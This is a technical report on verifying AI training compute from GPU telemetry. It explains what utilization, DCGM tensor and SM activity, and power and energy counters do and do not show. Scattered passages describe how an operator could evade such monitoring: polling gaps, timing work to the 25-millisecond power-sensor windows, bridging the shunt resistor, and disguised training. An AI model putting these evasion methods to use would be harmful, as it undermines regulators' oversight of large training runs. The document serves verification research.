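# Using on-device GPU telemetry to verify AI training: what utilization, power and throughput counters can and cannot show

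## What is to be verified and what a GPU reports about itself

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. While running, every GPU reports how busy it is, how much power it draws, how fast its clock runs and how much of its memory is full. These readings are called telemetry, and data-center engineers have long used them to find faults and idle machines. Researchers in AI governance want to use them as evidence about AI training. The verifier is the party that would rely on this evidence (a regulator, an auditor or a cloud provider), and the operator is the party that runs the GPUs and controls their software.

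Suppose an operator owns 10,000 H100s, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and hands a regulator a month of telemetry from all of them, one row per chip per second. The file has about 26 billion rows. The operator says that they rule out a large training run, because the chips spent the month answering customers' queries with a finished model. A second operator hands over a similar file for the opposite reason, to show that a training run it had declared did take place on its chips and was no bigger than declared. To judge either story, the regulator has to keep apart five claims that such a file might support:

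1. The chip was active. Some program was running on it.
2. It used so much energy over the month.
3. It executed so many FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which for present purposes means one addition or one multiplication.
4. Those FLOP were training. They went into changing a model's weights, and not into running a finished model, simulating the climate or multiplying random numbers.
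5. The record is authentic and complete. The rows come from the chips they name, nobody has altered them, and no chip or hour is missing.

The second, third and fourth claims each need evidence beyond what supports the claim before. A chip can be active while drawing little power. Its energy use in kilowatt-hours doesn't determine how many operations it performed, and the number of operations doesn't show what they were for. Authenticity is a different sort of claim because all the others depend on it.

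Completeness matters more to one operator than to the other. To establish that a declared run took place, genuine rows from the chips involved would go a long way, even if rows from other chips were missing. To establish that no run took place, the regulator needs every chip and every hour, including any chips the operator never mentioned. (The second operator's "no bigger than declared" is a claim of this harder kind too.)

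### Why a regulator would ask

Several laws impose duties based on the number of operations used to train a model. In the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still lists that threshold as of 27 July 2026, though the European Commission can change it. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for such models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August, concerned safety, security and copyright rather than compute totals, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

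The Commission's guidelines already let a provider estimate its training compute either by tracking GPU usage or from the model's architecture, within a 30 percent margin of error, according to the trade news site PPC Land. But the provider reports this estimate itself, so a verifier who doubts the provider needs more evidence.

The usual threshold in the United States is ten times higher. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have adopted the same figure, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Executive Order 14110 had used 10^26 for a federal reporting duty from October 2023, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and the administration's 2026 order on frontier models sets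 no compute threshold. California's threshold could change, because the state's Department of Technology must review the statute's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The review must consider, among other things, whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A panel that Governor Newsom convened has since recommended that developers also disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported in November 2026. This recommendation, which is not law, would require sorting compute by purpose, which is harder than measuring the total.

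An H100 can execute about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the operator's 10,000 H100s could execute at most about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. That is too little for a 10^26 run, even if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the ceiling, provided the operator has no other chips and did no earlier work on the same model. The chips would cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if they spent the month training one model at about 39 percent of their peak 16-bit rate. To find out whether they did, the regulator has to know both how heavily the chips were used and what they were used for.

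Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a regulatory measure partly because outsiders can check it. They argue that a cloud provider can monitor and verify how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model's architecture or training data. Their example is an A100, the predecessor of the H100, which at 312 trillion FLOP per second executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. They call this a simplification, and it assumes both that the chip runs at its peak rate all week and that all of its work is training. The argument for external verification is strong for the amount of compute but much weaker for its purpose.

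*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out how governments might enforce rules on large training runs by monitoring chips, and much of the later work on verification starts from it. The developer, called the Prover, wants to demonstrate compliance to a Verifier and will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Firmware on the chip would interrupt it at random moments, copy the piece of the model's weights then in its memory, and record a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that in practice no other weights would match. The scheme makes almost no use of readings of how busy a chip is. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run (data, settings, intermediate weights) and would have to show that the transcript leads to the fingerprinted weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that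 nobody could build up an undeclared stock.

Shavit also estimated how many inspections this would take in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90 percent chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP training run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

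The scheme requires chips running training jobs to log weights, but these chips also do climate modeling and other scientific work, which is exempt. Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to determine which kind of job a given chip is running. Until someone finds a reliable method, Shavit concluded, some chips must stay outside the system, and the guarantee then covers only the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor. Ordinary telemetry is attractive here because GPUs already produce it without new firmware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to identify training jobs with telemetry alone.

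### The parts of a GPU that the readings describe

A GPU runs kernels, which are programs that the host computer launches on it. A kernel might perform one matrix multiplication, for example, and a training run launches kernels almost continuously. The hardware spreads each kernel over the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processing blocks that make up most of the chip. The SXM version of the H100, which is used in large AI servers, has 132 SMs. A kernel may fill all 132 or only one, so "busy" can describe very different levels of use.

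Each SM contains tensor cores, which multiply small matrices and do nearly all the arithmetic of modern AI, and ordinary arithmetic units for everything else. They all run on a clock that ticks a little under two billion times a second on an H100 at full speed and slows down when the chip gets too hot or reaches its power limit. A GPU's peak rate is the number of operations it can do per tick multiplied by the ticks per second, so a slower clock lowers the peak rate.

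The numbers sit in device memory, which is 80 gigabytes on the most common H100. A model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) needs 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, before counting anything else that training stores. Developers therefore split the weights into shards and put one on each chip, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Within a server, this traffic goes mostly over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. PCIe, a general-purpose bus, connects each GPU to its host computer, and a network joins the servers. As Shavit notes, inference (running a model with its weights fixed) needs far less bandwidth between chips than large-scale training, which makes link traffic a promising thing to measure.

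### What happens in a training step

Training repeats a three-part step a very large number of times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The backward pass works back through the model from the errors in those predictions to compute the gradients, meaning how strongly and in which direction a change to each weight would reduce the error. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to change the weights. Inference uses only the forward pass.

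As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference, which runs only the forward pass, takes about 2. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about 4 FLOP because it needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradients of the weights. Rahman and Tajdari use the same two-to-one ratio and treat it as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to disguise training. The optimizer update happens only once per step, regardless of how many tokens are in the batch, so it adds almost nothing.

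We can check the rule against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that Shavit lists. The rule omits the computation for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, only the parameters in that part count.

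By the same rule, a verifier who knows only the total FLOP cannot tell whether the GPUs did training or inference. Those 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens or run the trained model on 900 billion.

### From the chip to the log

A reading begins either at a sensor, as with power and temperature, or at a hardware counter, a small circuit that adds up events such as the cycles in which some unit was active. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, collects these values. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, makes the basic ones available to other programs, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi prints them. Rahman and Tajdari polled nine of them once a second:

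- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the SMs and of the memory
- PCIe traffic out of and into the GPU

Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has these nine counters, and polling them doesn't measurably slow the chip down. None of them is specific to the tensor cores.

An operator needs NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) to collect profiling metrics. *Profiling*, NVIDIA's documentation for this part of DCGM, describes a background process called the host engine, which needs administrator rights to read the hardware counters. It publishes each metric as a numbered field: 1002 is SM activity, 1004 is tensor activity, 1005 is device-memory traffic, and other fields give the bytes sent over NVLink and PCIe. The values update once a second by default and at most ten times a second. A monitoring program then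 writes them to a file or database, and the regulator receives this log.

NVIDIA describes DCGM profiling metrics as "interval averages, not a kernel trace", and they don't identify the kernel or line of code behind a number. One row may cover nearly two billion clock cycles and a great many kernels. NVIDIA supplies a load generator for testing the counters, which only multiplies matrices, with no model and no data. On an A100, it produces rows with about 97 percent activity for the compute engine and 93 percent for the tensor cores. A verifier could correctly infer from those two columns that the tensor cores were busy, but would be wrong to infer training. The third column might cast doubt on that inference, since it shows no device-memory traffic, and a real training run reads and writes that memory constantly.

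How far the readings can be trusted depends on who controls the machine that runs the software on this route, from the driver to the log file. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud tenant who rents GPUs and controls only its own programs, while the provider takes the readings at a lower level that the tenant can't reach. The second is an operator who owns the hardware and controls the whole route. For the second case, their results assume a hardware mechanism that prevents the operator from switching off the polling, altering the values or inventing them.

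## What utilization readings measure

GPU utilization is the percentage that nvidia-smi prints for each chip, and it is usually what people mean when they call a GPU busy. NVIDIA's reference page for the underlying NVML reading, *nvmlUtilization_t*, defines it as the percentage of time over the last sample period in which one or more kernels were executing. The page defines memory utilization as the percentage of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its device memory, which is easy to confuse with the amount of memory in use. A chip that holds 70 gigabytes of weights while serving no requests has most of its memory in use, but its memory utilization is close to zero.

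GPU utilization and memory utilization are both shares of time, so they don't measure how much of the hardware is in use or how much data moves. A kernel on a single SM raises GPU utilization as much as a kernel that runs for the same time on all 132 SMs of an H100. Light but continuous memory traffic raises memory utilization as much as heavy continuous traffic does.

### The finer readings from DCGM

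DCGM's definitions refer to warps. A kernel consists of many threads, which run the same instructions on different data, and the hardware handles threads in groups of 32 called warps. An SM of an A100 or H100 can hold at most 64 warps at a time. The table lists the two NVML readings and the five main activity readings that NVIDIA documents for DCGM, with their field numbers. The last column shows the value each reading would have while an endless loop occupies one of an A100's 108 SMs and the other 107 are idle.

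| Reading | What it measures | Loop on one SM |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization (NVML) | Share of time with at least one kernel running | 100% |
| Memory utilization (NVML) | Share of time with any reading or writing of device memory | about 0% |
| Graphics-engine activity (1001) | Share of time with any part of the graphics or compute engines busy | 100% |
| SM activity (1002) | Share of time an SM had at least one warp on it, averaged over all SMs | 0.9% |
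| SM occupancy (1003) | Warps on the SMs as a share of the most they can hold | 0.01% for one warp |
| Tensor activity (1004) | Share of cycles in which the tensor-core pipeline was active | 0% |
| Memory-bandwidth activity (1005) | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from device memory | about 0% |

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, ran this loop on an A100 for 20 seconds at a time, varying the number of SMs it occupied. With one SM in use, nvidia-smi can still report 100 percent, while SM activity is 1/108, or 0.9 percent. (The other entries in the column follow from the definitions.) A verifier with only the nvidia-smi figure could not distinguish this loop from a kernel that fills the chip.

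High SM activity shows that programs occupied the chip, but not that they computed anything. NVIDIA counts a warp as active even while it waits for data from memory, and some ordinary AI work involves a lot of waiting. When a language model generates an answer token by token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory for each new token and does little arithmetic with them. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (Elvinger, Strati and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft measurement that found compute utilization below 10 percent during token generation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on A100s.

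Elvinger and colleagues also wrote a kernel for the H100 that only sleeps. It puts four warps on each of the 132 SMs, so by NVIDIA's definition SM activity would be about 100 percent while it runs, even though it does no useful arithmetic. When they ran it alongside a Llama model, the sleeping warps took up room on the SMs, so some of the model's kernels had to wait, and the 90th-percentile time between tokens rose from 7.5 to 16.6 milliseconds.

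SM occupancy is a poor guide to how hard a chip is working, even though it looks like a finer version of SM activity. A chip with low occupancy can still be busy. Elvinger and colleagues also ran a kernel that multiplies numbers with four of a possible 64 warps per SM, or 6.25 percent occupancy. If the chip had been as empty as that suggests, two copies could have run side by side at full speed, but each took 1.73 times as long.

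### What 20 percent tensor activity can mean

Tensor activity comes closest to measuring AI arithmetic. NVIDIA defines 100 percent as one tensor instruction every other cycle for the whole interval. The reading is an average over both the SMs and time, so 20 percent can mean that a fifth of the SMs ran their tensor cores at the full rate for the whole interval, that all of the SMs ran them at a fifth of the full rate, or that all of the SMs ran them at the full rate for a fifth of the interval. NVIDIA lists these cases, notes that any combination of them is also possible, and suggests looking at SM activity to tell them apart.

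That works only in part. SM activity would be near 100 percent if every SM was working at a fifth of its rate. But it would be about 20 percent both for a fifth of the chip working all the time and for the whole chip working a fifth of the time, assuming that everything else was idle. GPU utilization separates those two, since it would be 100 percent when a fifth of the chip never stops and 20 percent when the whole chip works in a burst. So the crude reading is still worth having next to the finer ones. (For counting operations the difference hardly matters, because at the same clock speed and precision all of these situations produce the same total.)

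*AIMeter* (2025), which describes a tool for measuring the energy use of AI workloads, reports a run that averaged almost exactly 20 percent tensor activity, with 60 percent SM activity and 64 percent GPU utilization. Tensor activity peaked at 94 percent, and its most common value was zero. The average came from bursts, so the chip may never have worked steadily at a fifth of its peak rate.

The hardware keeps separate counts for each SM. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) recovered them from the data behind NVIDIA's profiler on an H20, a chip of the same generation as the H100. The recovered active-cycle counts had a median error of 0.0 percent and a maximum of 0.2 percent on test kernels that gave different SMs different amounts of work and timed themselves. Per-SM values would show whether a fifth of the chip had been working or all of it. But profilers are developers' tools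 for examining one program at a time, and the SM activity that DCGM publishes for continuous monitoring is an average over all SMs.

### A cluster read ten times a second

Sheinberg and colleagues also compared the two tools on real jobs. Their paper appeared in October 2026, but they collected the data in fall 2024 on a Princeton research cluster of 319 A100s in 89 servers. Their program queried DCGM every 100 milliseconds and used under one percent of one processor core on each server. In the ten days they analyzed, 150 people submitted 7,399 jobs. Half of the jobs averaged below 5 percent SM activity.

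For each job, the researchers divided the average utilization that nvidia-smi reported by the average from DCGM. They conclude that the nvidia-smi metric can overstate the use of SMs "by orders of magnitude". By NVIDIA's definition, the factor can hardly exceed 108 on an A100, because a running kernel occupies at least one of the chip's 108 SMs. The overstatement is therefore limited to about two orders of magnitude, which is still enough for a nearly empty chip to appear full.

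The cluster as a whole averaged 29 percent, although the median job was below 5 percent, because the median gives a one-minute job the same weight as a job that runs overnight. One job in seven lasted less than a minute and never used its GPU, and together these jobs took up 0.02 percent of the reserved GPU time. Longer jobs used their GPUs more. Among single-GPU jobs that ran for more than eight hours, a third averaged above 50 percent SM activity, compared with a tenth of all single-GPU jobs. A verifier interested in large training runs should therefore add up chip-hours and ignore the share of jobs that look idle.

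These percentages can't be taken as typical of an AI company, because chemists and chemical engineers reserved about 61 percent of the GPU time on the Princeton cluster, computer scientists reserved 5 percent, and only seven jobs used more than one server. The gap between the two tools does carry over, since it comes from their definitions and not from who was using the chips.

*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for preferring SM activity to the utilization figure from nvidia-smi. In four weeks of readings from 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University, power draw correlated at 0.95 with SM activity and at 0.79 with the nvidia-smi figure.

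### Sample periods and the 100-millisecond floor

Each GPU utilization reading covers only the latest sample period, which lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. A program that polls once a minute therefore measures at most one second in sixty. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a proposal for managing GPUs at universities, samples utilization at that rate and classes a machine as idle after 30 minutes below 5 percent. If the figure comes from NVML, that classification is based on about 30 readings, which together cover at most 30 seconds of the half hour. This is enough to find a machine that somebody forgot to release, but an operator who knows when the polling happens can evade it by scheduling work between polls.

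For DCGM's activity readings, the hardware counts active cycles continuously, and software calculates the average between one reading and the next. On the H100 and later chips, DCGM gets these averages from GPM, a newer part of NVML. Wassermann and colleagues, who used GPM directly, point out that the average includes everything the chip executed between the two readings, so it doesn't miss short bursts of work. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, readings must be more than 100 milliseconds apart, and DCGM has the same minimum. This minimum limits the detail in the record but leaves no gaps, so readings taken once a minute can still give a complete total for a month.

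Other purposes require finer time resolution. Individual kernels last from microseconds to a few milliseconds, so even the shortest-interval DCGM reading averages over many of them. Sheinberg and colleagues compared intervals of 10 seconds, 1 second and 100 milliseconds for the same program, and the deep troughs in SM activity disappeared as the interval grew. One of their jobs, probably AI training on 16 GPUs, left its chips idle for one second in every seven for twelve hours. A ten-second average would hide most of that pattern.

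SM activity can also overstate how long a GPU was busy, because the clock slows down when the GPU is idle. NVIDIA's profiling guide describes SM activity as a fraction of time, but NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the current catalogue of DCGM fields, defines it as a ratio of cycles. The two agree only if the clock speed stays constant. If all SMs of an H100 work for half a second at 1,980 MHz and then rest for half a second at 345 MHz, the chip is busy 50 percent of the time. But 990 million of the 1,162 million cycles fall in the busy half, so SM activity reads 85 percent.

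Wassermann and colleagues noticed the problem because some of their SM readings were higher than GPU utilization, which should be impossible if both are shares of time. They worked out a correction from the clock speeds and checked it on a chemistry program and several standard benchmarks against Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for single kernels. The raw SM activity was off by 28 percentage points on average and the corrected figure by 2. (Not all of the 28 points come from the clock. The correction also removes the idle time between kernels, which a profiler of single kernels leaves out.)

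### Older chips and divided chips

On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, and on earlier generations, DCGM cannot always read all of its counters at once. NVIDIA says this is because some groups of counters need the same circuits. A V100 from 2017, for example, cannot measure SM activity and tensor activity together, although a T4 from 2018 can. If a user requests both on a V100, DCGM switches between the groups and estimates each from the part of the time it observed, which is called multiplexing. Multiplexed readings are no longer guaranteed to capture every burst, and at high sampling rates some of them come back as zero. The restriction ended with Hopper, the H100's generation.

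Zeros can have other causes as well. An older edition of NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* lists a known issue on the V100, where the metrics may drop to 0 after a while if two or more programs have the GPU open. A pause in collection leaves blanks rather than zeros. On V100s, a verifier should ask the operator about a column of zeros, especially when power draw or memory in use suggests that the chip was active.

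Partitioning can also make a busy GPU appear partly idle. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature lets an operator split a data-center GPU into as many as seven partitions and give each to a different user. In NVIDIA's example, an A100 has two partitions of 42 SMs each, out of the 98 available in this mode. Both partitions are 98.6 percent active, but the reading for the whole GPU is 84.5 percent because the 14 SMs outside them count as idle. An H100 loses a similar share when split into seven of its smallest partitions. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured 16 SMs in each, which leaves 15 percent of the chip unused.

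The whole-GPU reading can also be wrong. In *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes an H100 with four partitions, each at least 98 percent active. Graphics-engine activity for the whole chip should have been about 93 percent by NVIDIA's formula, but DCGM showed 42. The same row showed 88 percent tensor activity, so the 42 is almost certainly wrong. This is one user's report, and it may reflect a bug in one version of the software. NVML's GPU utilization reading is no substitute, because it does not work for individual partitions, according to *Dashboard fails to show utilization for nodes with MIG slice*, a thread on the forum of the distributed-computing framework Ray. A verifier needs the DCGM rows for each partition and a record of how the operator had divided the chip at the time.

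The catalogue of fields changes too. SM activity is still field 1002, but the current catalogue no longer uses the name given in NVIDIA's profiling guide, so a verifier should ask for field numbers and software versions. The two documents also differ on whether the NVLink byte counts include protocol headers. A given GPU may not support every field listed. The Princeton group collected DCGM's counters from 319 A100s for months, so Schieffer and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they call system-wide monitoring of compute throughput and memory bandwidth impractical on anything older than Hopper.

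### When a low reading is evidence of absence

If the readings are genuine and complete, they show that something ran on a particular chip, about how much of the chip it occupied, and for how long, but not what it was. They are more useful for ruling things out. Even GPU utilization helps with this when it is low, because a chip performs no operations while no kernel is running. If kernels ran for 3 percent of the month, the chip did at most 3 percent of the computation it could have done. High GPU utilization is very weak evidence of heavy computation, since one active SM is enough to produce it. Low SM activity gives a tighter limit than low GPU utilization, and low tensor activity gives a still tighter one for matrix multiplication.

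The operator with 10,000 H100s has a thirty-day ceiling of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. An average tensor activity of 2 percent would limit the tensor cores to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 10^24 in 8-bit arithmetic. The ordinary arithmetic units might still have been busy, but they are much slower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives 256 operations per cycle for the ordinary units of an H100's SM in 32-bit arithmetic, against 4,096 for its tensor cores in 16-bit. Running all month without a pause, the ordinary units would add about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25, so these chips did not carry out a run of that size during the month. Changes in clock speed don't weaken the argument, since a slower clock means fewer cycles to compute in.

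The same utilization percentage represents more computation in a larger fleet. An operator with 100,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in thirty days at an average of 3.9 percent of peak, which is below the 5 percent line that the university proposal uses for idle machines. The fleet average would be the same if 10,000 of the chips trained a model at 39 percent of peak while the other 90,000 stood idle. A verifier therefore needs the rows for each chip, and should compare the total computation they allow with the compute threshold instead of judging whether the percentages look low.

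Mid-range readings rule out very little, so an operator cannot use mediocre utilization to prove that its chips were not training. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters and found that training jobs over two weeks averaged about 20 percent MFU (model FLOPs utilization, the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into operations the model requires), below the 35 to 50 percent they regard as healthy. Even at 20 percent, 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about two months.

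The most convincing evidence that an operator was idle may be readings that monitoring programs have had little reason to collect. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* now lists running totals since the last reboot, including elapsed SM cycles, active SM cycles and tensor-active cycles, and DCGM's catalogue has matching fields. As recently as January 2026, Wassermann and colleagues wrote that users could not retrieve such raw counts directly. On a chip that supports these totals, a verifier could read them on the first and last days of a month and calculate the activity in between from the difference, even if the entire log for that period were missing. A reboot presumably resets the totals to zero, so the verifier would also have to know about every reboot.

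## What power and energy readings measure

A chip can't compute without electricity, so a record of energy use might put an upper bound on how much an operator computed, even where nobody logged tensor activity. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs report their power draw in watts and keep a running total of energy in millijoules. These readings are good evidence of how much energy the chips used but much weaker evidence of how many operations they executed, because the energy used per operation can vary more than tenfold on the same chip.

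### How a GPU measures its own power

Current on its way to the GPU passes through a shunt resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm. A monitoring chip determines the current from the voltage across the resistor, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power in watts. Firmware averages the measurements over a short window, and the driver reports the result. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found this circuit on most NVIDIA models from the Kepler generation of 2012 onward. Some older and cheaper cards lack it and estimate power from the activity of their components. Overclockers have long known that bridging the resistor lets a card exceed its power limit, because some of the current then bypasses the resistor and the power reading falls. An operator could solder the same kind of bridge to lower the readings.

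Software can request the result in several forms:

- Instantaneous power is the latest short measurement. On an H100 it is an average over 25 milliseconds, and a new value appears every 100 milliseconds.
- Average power covers the past second. It is the default on an H100, and it takes a full second to catch up when the load jumps.
- Cumulative energy is a running total since the driver was last loaded.

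The energy counter is the most convenient way to measure a month's total. As with the running totals of SM cycles, a reading at each end is enough, provided the verifier knows of any driver reloads. Researchers also prefer the counter for short measurements. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it because one-second averages blur brief bursts of token generation and the gaps between them. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports a similar problem on AMD's MI250X, where the power value is a running average, and instead calculates power from successive readings of the energy counter.

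### The 5 percent error and the missing 75 milliseconds

NVIDIA documented its power readings as accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations and connected an external meter to the 20 or so in their laboratory. They found an error of roughly 5 percent, which would be 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts. Each card's error was consistent. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card, the on-board readings plotted against the meter's formed an almost perfectly straight line with a slightly wrong slope. The likely cause is the manufacturing tolerance of the resistor, which differs from card to card, so much of the error should cancel out across 10,000 chips, though Yang and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

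Their better-known finding is that the A100 and H100 measure power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. They ran a program that switched the chip between high and low power about every 100 milliseconds. Readings that averaged the whole 100 milliseconds would stay flat, halfway between the two levels. They did on the RTX 3090, but on the A100 they swung up and down. The researchers worked out the 25-millisecond figure by fitting different window lengths to the data. A 325-millisecond program on an A100 could therefore register anywhere from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor sampled.

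This is a serious problem for anyone timing a short program, but a much smaller one for a verifier with a month of data. Thirty days contain about 26 million of these windows per chip, enough to give an accurate average unless the load keeps rising and falling in step with the sensor. The worst case Yang and colleagues tried was a load with a 100-millisecond cycle, for which the errors had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. They reduced that to below 5 percent by inserting a few 25-millisecond delays, which shifted the load relative to the windows. Users can't choose when the windows begin, so an operator who wanted to hide work between them would have to infer their timing from the readings and keep the work matched to it on every chip.

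When the study ran each of nine ordinary programs once and trusted the readings, the average energy error was 39 percent. A better procedure cut this to 5 percent, mostly by running each program repeatedly, with delays where needed, and discarding the earliest readings. A long log already gets most of that benefit, so the 39 percent figure should be applied to long logs with care.

### What later drivers and chips changed

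NVIDIA began reporting instantaneous and average power separately in a spring 2023 driver update. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external measuring device, describes the change as an improvement but the on-board readings as still too infrequent for studying single kernels. Researchers have had to make their kernels run orders of magnitude longer to collect enough samples.

The same power reading can also cover different components on different chips. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a conventional processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that "instant" power included the processor and probably its memory, while "average" power covered the GPU alone. A verifier therefore couldn't directly compare instant readings from a GH200 with those from an H100.

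It is unclear whether the energy counter shares the 25-millisecond limitation. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats the counter as exact for its purposes because the hardware adds up the energy itself. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) says the sampling problem affects the counter too, and calls naive use of the counter unreliable on the A100 and H100. But the 2023 experiments it cites tested power readings, so they don't show how the counter behaves. The counter could be adding up continuous measurements or the same partial measurements that the power readings rely on. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the counter on the A100, and they adopt 5 percent as a working assumption.

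Yang and colleagues tested GPUs only up to Hopper, so there is even less evidence for Blackwell, the next generation. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* reports that the Blackwell server cards in a university cluster have the energy counter, although nvidia-smi's list of fields had suggested otherwise. The counter's presence does not show how much of the runtime its sensor samples.

### A check at the wall socket

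An external meter avoids these doubts and can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) measures a server with four H100s using a laboratory instrument accurate to 0.07 percent of the reading plus 0.04 percent of the measuring range. But the instrument measures the whole server, including processors, memory and fans.

Rahman and Tajdari did a cheaper version of this check while testing their training detector. They plugged a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a Blackwell gaming card, into a consumer smart plug and recorded both readings once a second during 49 workloads. Thirteen of these were ordinary (training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and an idle machine), and the other 36 disguised their training. On the ordinary workloads, the best fit was:

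wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU-reported power + 76 watts

When the GPU's reported power rose by 100 watts, the plug's reading rose by about 97, and the rest of the computer accounted for the fixed 76 watts. This rules out a grossly wrong sensor but can't confirm accuracy to a few percent. Individual readings differed from the fitted line by 38 watts (root mean square). A computer's power supply also wastes some electricity, so a perfect GPU sensor should have given a slope slightly above 1, rather than about 0.97. Both devices recorded only once a second, so the test couldn't reveal gaps of 75 milliseconds.

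Across all 49 workloads, the slope rose to 1.50. Several of the disguised programs kept the computer's main processor busy, which raised the power used outside the GPU to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. GPU telemetry does not record that extra load. A verifier who also had a reading of power use outside the GPU would have had reason to look more closely at those programs.

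A verifier comparing GPU energy readings with a data center's electricity meter would first need to know what else the meter covers. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regression to predict the total energy of a system serving language models from GPU-reported energy alone, and was off by 28 to 44 percent on average, depending on the model. A mismatch of that size between the GPU readings and the meter could occur without any deception.

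### Why equal power can mean unequal work

Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a chip as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power the chip draws regardless of computation. A verifier who knew r and P₀ could read F straight off a power meter. But the operator controls r. Transistors use energy mainly when they switch between 0 and 1, so r depends on how many of them switch for each operation and on the square of the supply voltage. The clock speed itself drops out, because a chip that runs twice as fast uses energy twice as fast and also completes twice as many operations. It matters only indirectly, since higher clock speeds need higher voltage.

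The researchers ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 variations to measure the range of r. For each factor, the table gives the ratio of the highest r to the lowest with the other factors held fixed.

| What changes | Ratio in energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 |
| Whether the data fit in the on-chip cache | 1.04 |
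| Supply voltage, which follows the clock speed | about 1.5 (estimated) |

The voltage figure is an estimate because the researchers couldn't fix the clock speed on the cluster. Across all the measurements, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). For 16-bit floating point alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. A verifier who knew the chip, the format, the approximate clock speed and that the chip had done only large matrix multiplications would still be uncertain by a factor of two.

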